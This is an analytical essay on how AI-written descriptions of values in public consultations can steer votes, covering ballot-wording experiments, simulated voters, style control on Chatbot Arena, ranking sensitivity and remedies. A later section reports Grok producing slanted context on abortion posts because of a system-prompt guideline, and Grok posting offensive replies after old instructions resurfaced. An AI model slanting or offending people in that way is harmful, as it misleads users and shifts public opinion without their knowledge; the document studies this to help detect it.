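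Talking to voters is useful for testing value descriptions because it can reveal how people misread them. A split-ballot experiment might show that a description lost votes, but it probably wouldn't reveal that voters had read "devolved" as "deprived". The Commission also treated perceived bias as a problem in itself. It judged the EU question "not significantly leading" but still changed it, because people who believed the wording was unfair might not accept the result.

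However, the interviews did not measure how the wording affected votes. Participants in the Scottish test guessed that "Do you agree" would influence only people who were very undecided or easily led. Ipsos later wrote in *How much does the referendum question matter?* that the wording probably wouldn't affect the outcome. Since people are poor judges of how wording affects them, measuring the effect requires an experiment.

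### Experiments on ballot wording

Polls on Scottish independence suggest that the wording could matter in a close vote. In January 2012, the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft commissioned a poll that put three different questions to separate groups, 3,090 people in all. Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Is Alex Salmond's referendum question biased?* (2012) gives the results:

| Question | For independence |
|---|---|
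| "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" | 41% |
| "Do you agree or disagree that Scotland should be an independent country?" | 39% |
| Whether Scotland should "become an independent country" or stay in the United Kingdom | 33% |

The difference between 41% and 39% is within the margin of error. The drop to 33% is too large for chance, but that question left out "Do you agree", replaced "be" with "become" and mentioned the United Kingdom. We can't tell from the poll which change mattered, which is a good reason to vary one thing at a time.

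Ford, Johns and Garry repeated the exercise in 2021 with 2,837 Scots, randomly assigning each to the "Do you agree" question, the 2014 question or a choice between remaining in the United Kingdom and leaving it. Support for independence was over 50% with "Do you agree" and lowest with the remain-or-leave question, and the gap between those two was just about significant. With around 945 people per question, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of more than 6 points, so it provides little evidence about the smaller differences. The result is still striking because Scots had been arguing about independence for a decade, whereas voters have rarely thought about a value description before they see it.

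Other information can weaken the effect of wording. In an experiment published in 2015, Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan had people vote on ballot measures about same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion. The experiment was part of a 2010 survey that more than 6,000 Americans completed. Each measure came with one of two descriptions. One pair of descriptions was based on real ballot texts with different cost predictions, so Burnett and Kogan gave both the same prediction to keep people from responding to different facts. The wording changed support even on these divisive issues, but much less when people also saw which interest groups had endorsed each side.

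A vote on values usually comes without such endorsements, and an organiser can't count on voters to look up the source. In a smaller follow-up, Burnett and Kogan put a clearly visible link to the full legal text directly below the description, and only 6% of people clicked it.

### Whether simulated voters can replace people

Testing wording on thousands of voters costs money, but a language model can simulate thousands of voters almost for free. Researchers give the model a *persona*, a description of a particular person, and ask it to reply as that person would. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that people already use simulated respondents to try out questionnaires. Jigsaw's similar "simulated jury" predicts how far participants will agree with a proposition.

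Models can often reproduce a population's overall opinions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study in which the answers of GPT-3's simulated Americans correlated with those of real Americans at 0.90 to 0.94. But a wording test measures the difference between responses to two versions, and a model can get that difference wrong even when its average is right. If 64% of people endorse one wording and 56% endorse the other, a model that predicts 60% for both has the right average but misses the entire effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulated samples matched people's average answers but not the effects of particular factors on those answers.

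Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models can stand in for human participants. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, turned each participant in a survey experiment on perceived accuracy into a prompt, then ran the same analysis on the models' answers as on the people's. The models got the direction of several effects right, but the size of the effects varied from model to model. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites more encouraging work, in which models forecast the results of large collections of social-science experiments. It also sensibly suggests judging a model by whether its response to a change helps researchers anticipate people's response, even if its estimates are biased.

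Knowing only the direction of an effect would help an organiser choose which wordings to test, but not judge whether a 4-point lead is safe. Models may also react to changes that people would ignore, causing false alarms. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites research showing that models' survey answers depend on the order and labelling of the options. And if the same model writes the descriptions and simulates the voters, its votes may favour its own phrasing.

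Simulating more voters gives a more precise estimate of how the model responds to a wording, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the model and real people. To measure that gap, the organiser needs some human results on the same kind of text. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* frames the decision as whether to trust the simulated answers, correct them or discard them.

An organiser could start by running 30 candidate wordings through a model and rewriting those it flags as confusing or one-sided. She could then test the best ones on people, along with the slanted card, and compare the model's predictions with the votes. If the model predicted a 5-point effect and the votes showed none, she would know not to rely on it for the values she couldn't test on people.

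## Separating support for a value from the effect of its wording

When voters see several wordings of each value, the organiser gets a separate result for each wording. Discipline might get 52% endorsement with one wording and 58% with another. She needs one estimate per value, and she needs to know how much the ranking depends on which wordings people happened to read.

### Splitting up the variation

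Suppose each person votes on many values, and a computer picks the wording of each one at random. The organiser can then treat every vote as a sum:

vote = overall average + value + wording within the value + voter + remainder

The value part is the difference between a value's average over all its wordings and the average for all values. It measures support for the value itself. The wording part is the difference between one description's average and the average for its value. It measures the steering effect. The voter part accounts for people who endorse nearly everything or nearly nothing. The remainder covers a person's own opinion of a particular value, their reaction to a particular description, and chance.

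A mixed-effects model estimates how large each part tends to be. Wording's share of the variance in single votes understates its effect on the ranking, which depends on each description's average result. Suppose an endorsement scores 100 and a refusal 0, and 60% of votes are endorsements. Single votes then have a variance of 60 × 40, or 2,400. If the value part has a standard deviation of 8 points and the wording part has one of 3, wording accounts for only 9 of the 2,400, or 0.4%. Most of the rest comes from disagreement between people, which averages out in a large vote. The descriptions' average results therefore have a variance of 8² + 3², or 73, and wording accounts for 12% of it.

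A simpler summary is the share of pairs of values that stay in the same order when every value is reworded. The table assumes normal distributions, a standard deviation of 3 points for the effect of wording, and enough voters to make sampling error negligible.

| Standard deviation between values | Wordings per value | Variation in results due to the values | Pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|
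| 8 points | 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 8 points | 5 | 97% | 93% |
| 4 points | 1 | 64% | 72% |
| 4 points | 5 | 90% | 86% |

In the third row, more than a quarter of the pairs would swap places if the model wrote its descriptions again.

With real votes, the organiser can skip the formula. She draws one wording of each value at random, ranks the values, repeats this a thousand times and counts how often each pair keeps its order. The same draws give a range of ranks for each value, although with few votes per wording some of the movement will be chance. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote, publishes a similar range beside each model's rank. This "rank spread" gives the best and worst positions that fit the statistical uncertainty. A consultation could likewise report that a value came third but could have come between second and sixth.

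### Adding wording to paired comparisons

When people choose between two values, analysts usually use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each value a strength, written θ, and works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the basic model, the log-odds that A beats B are simply θA − θB. To allow for wording, the organiser counts some feature x in each description, such as the number of vivid details, and adds a term for it:

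log-odds that A beats B = (θA − θB) + β(xA − xB)

Here β is the advantage that one extra vivid detail brings. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes, so its log-odds are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. A's description has one more vivid detail than B's, and each detail adds 0.5. Then

θA − θB = 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095

which corresponds to 48% of the votes. A won, but it would narrowly lose if the two descriptions were equally vivid.

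This reversal depends heavily on β. An advantage of 0.5 turns an even contest into 62 to 38, which is about the most favourable estimate for vivid messages as a whole and a lot to expect from one detail. At the lower estimate of 57 to 43, β is about 0.28 and A would still win with 53%. β is also uncertain. If its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, A's adjusted share could be anywhere from 43% to 53%, so the organiser can't say which value has more support.

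She can't learn β from the 60% alone, because a strength difference of 0.405 with no wording effect would produce the same result as a difference of −0.095 with a β of 0.5. More voters won't help if each value has only one description. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes static covariates, which stay the same for an item in every comparison, from dynamic ones, which change between comparisons and help to separate an item's merit from other influences. In Moral Graph Elicitation each value had one card, so its vividness was static. An analyst could adjust those votes only by assuming that vividly described values had no more real support than the others, but whether they did is what the analysis has to establish. A split-ballot experiment makes vividness dynamic, so an analyst can estimate its effect from the votes.

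### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known use of this method is on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The models correspond to the values in a consultation, and their answers correspond to the descriptions. Each model writes a new answer to each request, so its style varies and analysts can estimate how much style affects the votes.

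The research group LMSYS, which then owned the site, introduced this adjustment as *style control* in *Does style matter?* (2024). The method drew on *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which had corrected for length in a test where a model judges the answers. LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted its headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

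After standardising these differences, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any kind of formatting. An answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes against an equally good rival. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and the leading model stayed first.

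When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher coefficient included some of the effect of length. Vivid cards are also usually longer, so an organiser who counts vivid details but ignores length will mistake some of the effect of length for an effect of vividness.

Arena later controlled for emojis and emotional tone as well. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and controlling for tone lowered the rank of expressive models such as Grok-3. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun. In a study of values, a single coefficient for "emotion" could similarly hide that emotional wording affects support for values about comfort differently from support for values about justice.

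Style control has been the default view of the leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes. In August 2025 the company went back to the basic model for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added features to adjust for voters favouring the answer on the left, and for the advantage a model had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

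An organiser can use the same method but would need to estimate the coefficients from their own votes. The estimates of the length coefficient in *RSI Arena* from two new sets of votes were 0.169, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.394. If the effect of length varies that much between sets of votes on chatbot answers, an organiser shouldn't assume that it is 0.249 for descriptions of values. The software is easier to reuse, because LMArena, as the company was then called, published ranking code that handles any kind of paired comparison and includes the extension for style.

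### Coding the features

The organiser needs to measure each feature of each description. Some features, such as length, are easy to measure. The lists on the discipline and curiosity cards have 25 and 24 words, so their length can't explain why curiosity won.

| Feature | How to code it | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count the words and use the relative difference | Treating an added exception as padding |
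| Examples | Count the single cases and record who appears in them | Counting a father and a former prisoner as the same thing |
| Concreteness | Average the ratings from a published word list, or ask people how easily they can picture the text | Scoring a metaphor such as "spark" as if it were a real spark |
| Emotion | Ask people or a model to judge the tone of the whole text | Judging the subject instead of the wording |

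A model can code thousands of texts cheaply. Arena had a Gemini model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore the subject and the user's messages. That instruction addresses the last error in the table, but the model may still make it.

Random coding errors usually make a feature's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose half of the descriptions contain an example and the model miscodes one description in ten, whether or not it contains one. A true effect of 5 points will then look like 4, and the organiser will adjust too little for it. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) links this kind of problem to a long line of research on measurement error.

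Coding errors that depend on a value's subject are worse. If the model codes every description of prayer as emotional, even the plain ones, the adjustment will lower the measured support for religious values to correct for an advantage their descriptions never had. The organiser can check for this by giving the model plain and vivid descriptions of many values and comparing its scores for the plain ones. If the plain card on prayer scores much higher than the plain card on punctuality, she should have people read both before she relies on the scores. Human coders should check at least a sample in any case, and with 85 values and three wordings of each, they can code all 255 descriptions.

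### When a feature belongs to the value

Coders may find that every faithful description of comforting the dying is emotional. If the analysis then adjusts for emotion, as though that description were no more emotional than one about keeping accurate records, it estimates support for a text that nobody could faithfully write. Length raises the same problem. A value with two exceptions takes more words to state than a value with none, so adjusting for length penalises participants who thought about exceptions.

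This is the main objection to adjusting votes for wording, and it also applies to style control. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may be better in substance, for instance because they explain their reasoning. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to a French site, warns that what remains of a model's rating after the adjustment "should not be read as pure skill".

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer advise researchers measuring the effect of negative campaign advertisements not to adjust for negative tone. Such advertisements usually have a negative tone, but it results from the attack on the opponent, so Fong and Grimmer treat it as part of what the researchers are studying.

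An organiser can apply the rule to values by asking whether a description would stay faithful if a feature changed. For instance, the plain rewrite of the curiosity card dropped the phrase about eyes lighting up but kept the clause about passing curiosity on. She should settle these questions before she sees the votes, as with the fidelity checklist.

Even a well-measured β doesn't solve the problem. Comparing votes for a restrained and an emotional description of comforting the dying can show how many votes the extra emotion brings. But that number can't predict how a description with no emotion would do, because no such description would be faithful to the value.

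### Why randomised wordings are safer

She can avoid most of this by averaging instead of adjusting. If each value has several faithful wordings and voters see them at random, its average result estimates its support across those wordings. Any warmth shared by all the faithful descriptions of comforting the dying still counts toward its result, but one lucky phrase counts for less. She doesn't have to list the features that might matter, count them or decide which ones belong to the value. But averaging can't remove the effect of a writing habit that appears in every version of a value, which is another reason not to let one model write them all.

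A researcher who wants to know why one wording did better, for example to advise whoever writes the next set, needs to study the effects of specific features of the texts. Randomising the texts isn't enough for this. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually assign only whole texts at random, not the single feature they care about, and that changing one feature often changes others.

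Fong and Grimmer show the consequences with invented figures for campaign advertisements:

| Advertisement | Turnout if not negative | Turnout if negative |
|---|---|---|
| Focuses on policy | 50% | 39% |
| Doesn't focus on policy | 40% | 35% |

Half of the advertisements focus on policy, so negativity lowers turnout by 8 points on average. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with two-thirds of the others. A researcher who randomly assigns the advertisements and compares the two groups will find a drop of 10.7 points, because the comparison includes part of the effect of having less policy content. A test of vivid cards against plain ones has the same problem if the vivid cards also mention more popular beneficiaries.

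They recommend writing many versions of each text, which few researchers do. They found 29 survey experiments with text in two leading political science journals, and 97% used a single version for each condition. In their own experiment, Americans read arguments for supporting protesters in Hong Kong. The argument they were testing, about past American commitments, came in 100 versions, and the design could produce 555,660 texts. Reading about the commitments raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale among 1,983 people in 2019, and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people in 2020.

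Many of the texts mentioned dates around 1990, which could have changed people's views by themselves. Because only some versions included dates, Fong and Grimmer could code them afterwards and adjust for them, and the effects fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With one version per condition, they would have had to run the experiment again, so adjusting afterwards is useful only if the feature varied between versions.

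One way to adjust for everything in a text at once is to convert each description into an embedding and compare descriptions with similar embeddings. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows why this can fail. To measure the effect of positive wording in product reviews, for instance, an analyst has to compare positive and negative reviews that are otherwise alike. But a detailed embedding also records words such as "loved" and "hated", so positive and negative reviews have very different embeddings and few comparable pairs remain. The paper proposes hiding the words that define the feature before training software to represent the rest, which reduced the error in simulations. In a consultation, an embedding of a value description also records the value itself, so adjusting for the whole embedding would remove the support the organiser is trying to measure.

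Language models make it practical to write many versions of a description, and Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose using these models to study the effects of texts. The versions still need checking, because awkward phrasing could affect a test. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a scale for grading generated texts, from barely usable to fully natural, which could help an organiser catch such phrasing beforehand.

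### How a ranking can magnify a small effect

These estimates all concern support for single values or pairs of values. The published result also depends on the rule that turns votes into a ranking, and a majority rule can magnify a small effect. In a moral graph, 48% agreement that one value is wiser than another produces no arrow, while 52% produces an arrow as strong as 90% would.

Take four values for the parent whose child won't do his homework, with invented votes:

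| Question | Share who say yes |
|---|---|
| Is encouragement wiser than discipline? | 66% |
| Is independence wiser than discipline? | 61% |
| Is curiosity wiser than encouragement? | 63% |
| Is independence wiser than encouragement? | 48% |

The first three votes create arrows. Now suppose a slightly warmer description of independence raises the last figure to 52% and changes nothing else. PageRank, with its usual setting of 85%, gives these scores:

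| Last vote | Discipline | Encouragement | Curiosity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, no arrow | 16.5% | 23.5% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| 52%, new arrow | 16.5% | 23.5% | 26.5% | 33.5% |

Curiosity loses first place although nobody changed its description or any vote about it, and no voter compared it with independence. At first, encouragement's whole contribution goes to curiosity. The new arrow sends half of it to independence, which already receives half of what discipline passes on.

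The same change affects the basic Bradley–Terry model far less, because the model uses the size of each majority. If every question has the same number of voters, it predicts that curiosity would beat independence with 66% of the votes before the change and 63% after it, and curiosity stays first. Bradley–Terry isn't the better rule for every purpose, though. Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank so that chains of judgements could raise the values of people with experience, but an organiser who wants that benefit also has to accept PageRank's greater sensitivity to such changes.

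Adding an arrow can also eliminate others, because Klingefjord and colleagues ignored all the arrows in any cycle they found in their graph. If an arrow supported by 52% of voters completed a cycle of three values, they would ignore the other two arrows as well, even if 80% of voters supported each.

PageRank's settings also affect the ranking. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that when AI models were ranked using Markov chains, the mathematics behind PageRank, the rankings depended heavily on how users configured the method. In the homework example, the winner changes no matter what share of its score a value passes on, but an organiser working with a graph of 85 values should try several settings.

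She can measure the sensitivity by recalculating the graph many times, each time shifting the vote shares by as much as a new wording plausibly would. If wording shifts each share in the homework example with a standard deviation of 3 points, the last vote passes 50% in about a quarter of the runs, so curiosity wins about three-quarters of the runs and independence wins the rest.

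## Writing and publishing descriptions that steer less

An organiser who learns that new wordings could change the winner can try to write descriptions that steer less, or decide not to publish a ranking. Nobody seems to have compared the possible remedies on value descriptions, so the case for each rests on related evidence.

### Making the descriptions alike

A fixed template gives every value the same parts, a similar length and the same number of examples. This removes some unearned advantages, such as the extra votes that longer answers get in Chatbot Arena. *Full-Stack Alignment* presents structured descriptions such as values cards as "a common language for values". But a shared template doesn't make descriptions equally concrete. The discipline and curiosity cards already had the same template and lists of almost equal length, yet only one described anything a voter could picture.

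A strict word limit also encourages writers to cut exceptions. A range of 30 to 60 words would work better, with a separate line for cases where the value doesn't apply. The "Religious Adherence" card had no such line, which may be partly why voters never saw "only with fellow Christians".

The organiser can also make every description plain or make them all equally vivid. Plain wording is the better default because coders can check it against the source more easily, and nobody has to judge whether an image of getting up at six is as attractive as one of asking one more question. Plain wording fails when a value, such as comforting the dying, can't be stated faithfully without emotion. Voters may also find it harder to see what an abstract sentence would mean in practice.

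### Using more writers and more wordings

Different models have different quirks, so using several of them limits the influence of any one model's quirks. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call a similar idea "neutrality through diversity". Using several models can't remove habits that they share, however. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from different companies, and in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

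Showing several wordings of each value at random and averaging the votes reduces the accidental effects of individual wordings, but not a bias that all the wordings share. Suppose all models describe autonomy in a way that adds 4 points to its support, and each description also happens to add or remove about 3 points. Averaging five descriptions reduces the accidental part to about 1.3 points but leaves the 4 points unchanged. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes the general point that averaging removes random noise but not the systematic errors that arise when framing and context shape people's preferences. At least one of the wordings should therefore come from a person.

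### Showing participants' own words

A quotation from the participant lets voters check the model's description. The quotation should come before the description, because AI summaries of product reviews had less than half as much influence on shoppers who had already read some reviews. It also has to be on the same page, since hardly anyone in the ballot experiment clicked the link to the legal text.

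Quotations matter most for people whose speech is handled badly by models. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* warns that summaries may favour formally educated participants, because models learn to summarise mainly from texts such as news articles and government reports. It also describes an EU-funded project in which models predicted policy choices more accurately for people who were liberal, college-educated or young. But quotations can also steer voters, who may think less of a value because a quotation supporting it is clumsy, or vote for it just because the quotation is eloquent. Rotating quotations from several supporters of the value reduces both problems.

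Own words have another use in consultations with several rounds. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* includes a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI edits everything people say to each other. Each person gives a weight λ to her original opinion and the rest to the edited opinions she reads. Each edit keeps a share m of the opinion and pulls the rest towards a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run change in average opinion is the average bias of a single edit multiplied by

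(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the network multiplies the bias by 1.6. A consultation with three rounds would multiply it by less, and the result comes from mathematics rather than an experiment on people. Still, the result is a reason to let participants read each other's own sentences between rounds.

Asking participants to correct the model's draft is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Paul Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political propositions. A model then wrote a paragraph for each view, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. The rate stayed below 30% even when the model had only a rating from 0 to 100 and had to guess the person's reasons.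 Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, but a lack of edits is weak evidence that a draft is accurate.

### Review by both sides

Supporters of a value are likely to notice when a description weakens it, and opponents are likely to notice when a description flatters it. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products or services, one of which included a surcharge for carbon emissions. Calling the surcharge a "tax" instead of an "offset" changed the preferences of Republicans and Independents but not Democrats, so a review panel of only Democrats might have approved either word.

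Names need particular care. *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (Bartels, 2003) describes a survey experiment in which Americans rated both "pro-life people" and "pro-choice people" much more favourably than "opponents of abortion" and "supporters of abortion". A description that uses the name one side chose for itself should do the same for the other side.

Review can go wrong if the two sides bargain until the text offends nobody, because nearly everyone may then endorse it without agreeing on any particular case. Reviewers should be able to object to a word, but whether it stays should depend on the source statement.

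### Competing descriptions and warnings

Showing two values together guards against agreement bias. It may also weaken framing effects, which Amsalem and Zoizner found were small when frames competed. Enríquez and colleagues also recommend offering people several options, because a single recommendation can anchor their judgement.

However, the choice of what to show beside a value can matter as much as its wording. In a 1950 study that Bartels recounts, 36% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% said so if they had first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. A computer should therefore pair the values at random. Showing many values at once would overload readers, a drawback that Fisher and colleagues also list for presenting every reasonable viewpoint.

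General warnings about AI bias have failed in experiments. A specific note, such as "another wording drew 7 points less support", might work better, but voters would also learn from it how other people had voted.

| Remedy | Extra work for 20 values | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Designing one template | Use it, with room for exceptions |
| Plain wording throughout | Rewriting vivid drafts | Use it unless it makes a value unfaithful |
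| Several models | One more draft per value for each model | Use two, plus a person |
| Four wordings per value | Checking 80 descriptions instead of 20 | Use it first if resources are short |
| Own words beside the description | Getting consent and removing personal details | Use it, and put the quotation first |
| Review by both sides | At least 40 reviews | Use it for every contested value |
| Competing descriptions | None for the writers, but voters read twice as much | Use random pairs |
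| Warnings | Almost none | Don't rely on them |

### Finding the instruction that causes a slant

An organiser can sometimes remove a slant at its source by changing the model's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced such a slant in "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X. When a user clicks the button, the AI model Grok adds three short points of context to a post. X publishes the feature's instructions, so the researchers could run them themselves.

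They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 and had Grok explain each post five times, which produced 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified the claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral. When a post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported its side and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its side and only 4% opposed it. The researchers measured the difference as

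support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

Their estimate was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response, and the researchers repeated the test with each one removed in turn. Three call for relevant context, nothing obvious and scientific evidence. The other reads, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) Including that guideline raised the support bias by 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 28. It also added 5 points to a smaller bias, Grok's greater tendency to contradict pro-choice posts. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

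The guideline doesn't mention abortion and explicitly calls for objectivity, so an auditor could easily have read it and seen no problem. The experiment covered one topic and didn't measure whether the slanted context changed readers' opinions.

xAI, the company behind Grok, used the same approach after the chatbot posted offensive replies in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions for 16 hours. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI blamed three lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one about reflecting the tone of the post. If several lines cause the same behaviour, removing just one may change nothing.

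An organiser can adapt the method to value descriptions:

1. Fix the model version and number every instruction in the prompt.
2. Collect about 40 source statements from each side of a relevant divide, such as religious and secular values.
3. Choose a measure of slant, such as how much more often the descriptions drop a stated limit on one side than on the other.
4. Generate five descriptions of each statement with the full prompt, then five more with each instruction left out.
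5. Shuffle all the descriptions and have coders score them without knowing which prompt produced them.
6. Calculate how much each instruction changes the slant. The sample size is 80 statements, not 400 descriptions, because five versions of one statement tend to share the same problems.
7. If no single instruction explains the slant, remove them in pairs and try each one alone.
8. Rewrite or delete the instruction responsible, then test the new prompt on fresh statements and check that the descriptions are still faithful.

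A prompt with six instructions would produce 2,800 descriptions. People can't read them all carefully, so a model has to do most of the scoring while people check a sample. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the obvious first instruction to test is the one asking for transitions that "seem like plausible gains in wisdom". If far fewer narrators end up happier when that instruction is removed, it is one source of the happy endings, but only a split-ballot experiment can show whether those endings win votes.

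### If no wording is neutral

A critic could object that if people partly form their values while answering, there is no fixed level of support for these remedies to reveal.

Bartels argues that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. Their values and beliefs are real but too incomplete to settle every choice. In 1997, Houston's city council reworded a referendum that had asked whether to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment". The new version asked whether to ban the city's use of affirmative action in hiring and contracting. Both versions would have had the same legal effect. Voters rejected the ban by 55% to 45%, though most observers thought the original wording would have passed. We can't choose between the wordings by checking which result matched what voters really wanted, because their answer depended on the wording. Bartels concludes that democratic theory needs a separate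 moral account of what makes one way of framing a question more appropriate than another.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI. If people form preferences while interacting with a system, satisfying those preferences doesn't show that the system respects the people, because it may have shaped what they want. The same criticism applies to a chatbot that interviews participants, describes their values and then asks whether they are satisfied.

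Other political scientists are less troubled by framing. In a 2001 article, James Druckman argued that people often follow a frame because they sensibly rely on sources they find credible. That defence is weaker for value descriptions, since voters have little basis for judging how well a model understands a stranger's values. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, attributes the apparent problem to scholars' expectations rather than to the public. In her view, representation helps to create public opinion, and its legitimacy depends on "reflexivity", roughly people's ability to question and contest what others claim on their behalf. By that standard, participants need a real chance to reject their cards, even if the wording is accurate.

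Fisher and colleagues agree that complete neutrality is impossible, because even a moderate position is a position and staying silent favours the stronger side. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds John Rawls's distinction between neutral procedures, aims and effects. Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible. An organiser can apply the same rules to every value and try not to favour any of them. She can't stop the wording from having an effect, but she can spread the effect over several wordings, measure it and publish the measurements.

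Unlike the Houston council, she also has a source statement for each description, so she can reject any wording that changes what the participant meant.

Randomising among faithful wordings still requires choosing which ones to include, and that choice can change the average. Suppose a participant's words fit both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", and people respond as they did in 1985. Average support would be about 56% if eight of ten wordings used "assistance to the poor" and two used "welfare", but about 28% if those numbers were reversed.

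It is also unclear why an average over wordings should have authority when no voter has endorsed it. And some changes of mind seem legitimate. The people who thought about American reporters in Russia were considering a principle of fairness that many of them cared about, so their 73% may deserve more weight than the original 36%, though measuring the difference can't settle whether it does.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that when someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference. The paper also suggests excluding or giving less weight to answers that reflect no preference. In its analysis, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Discounting answers this way may make sense for training data, but in a public consultation it would take votes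 away from people for being undecided. The organiser should keep their votes and report how uncertain the result is.

### What an auditor needs

| Record | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Source statements, the interviewer's questions and participants' consent | Whether each description is faithful, and which phrases came from the model |
| Every prompt, with the dates of any changes | Whether an instruction caused a slant |
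| Exact model versions and settings | Whether somebody else can reproduce the descriptions |
| Rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them | Whether the organiser kept the drafts most likely to win |
| Votes by wording, including the order and the competing value | How far the wording moved the votes |

Rejected drafts are the easiest of these to lose, because people rarely think of them as results. If the organiser generated ten descriptions of one value and published only the warmest, readers couldn't tell from the text.

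Source statements are the hardest to share because a few sentences about an abortion or a loss of faith can identify someone even without a name. Organisers should therefore ask for separate permission to show a quotation to voters, to give the interview to an auditor and to publish it. An auditor can read the full interviews under a confidentiality agreement while the public sees only edited extracts.

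The law won't provide this record. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An organiser who checks her descriptions carefully might therefore not have to label them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users.

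Current projects publish parts of the record, and CoVal is the most open about rewording. Hitzig and colleagues released participants' criteria as typed, with spelling mistakes, alongside the rewritten core version. But model-based classifiers had first removed criteria that seemed irrelevant, unclear, contradictory or "excessively subjective", so an auditor can't use the released criteria to check whether those removals were fair. Klingefjord and colleagues print some of the cards, one full interview and one story. Both projects showed voters only one wording of each item, so neither has data on how votes varied with wording.

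Enríquez and colleagues point out that Polis describes its method of grouping opinions as open source, and that communities can audit the algorithms of Deliberation.io, another platform. Open code lets outsiders check how a system processes votes, but not how people would have voted on different text. X publishes the instructions for "Explain this post", but outsiders had to run the test that revealed the slant.

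### A protocol for 500 people

This protocol assumes that the same 500 people take part in the interviews and the vote, with a few weeks in between.

1. Before the interviews, publish the question, the prompts, the model versions, the template and the rule for reporting results.
2. Interview the participants. Ask each one which of her own sentences states her value best, when the value would not apply, and which uses of her words she agrees to.
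3. Choose 20 values by a rule fixed in advance. For example, take the 15 that most participants expressed and draw five by lot from the rest, so that unusual values have a chance. Publish the full list as well.
4. Test the prompt for slanted instructions and correct it before writing any descriptions for the vote.
5. Write four plain descriptions of each value. Two come from models made by different companies, one from a person and one from participants' own sentences, lightly edited to fit the template.
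6. Have two coders check all 80 descriptions against their sources, and have at least one supporter and one opponent of each value review them. Replace any description that fails, and check the replacement.
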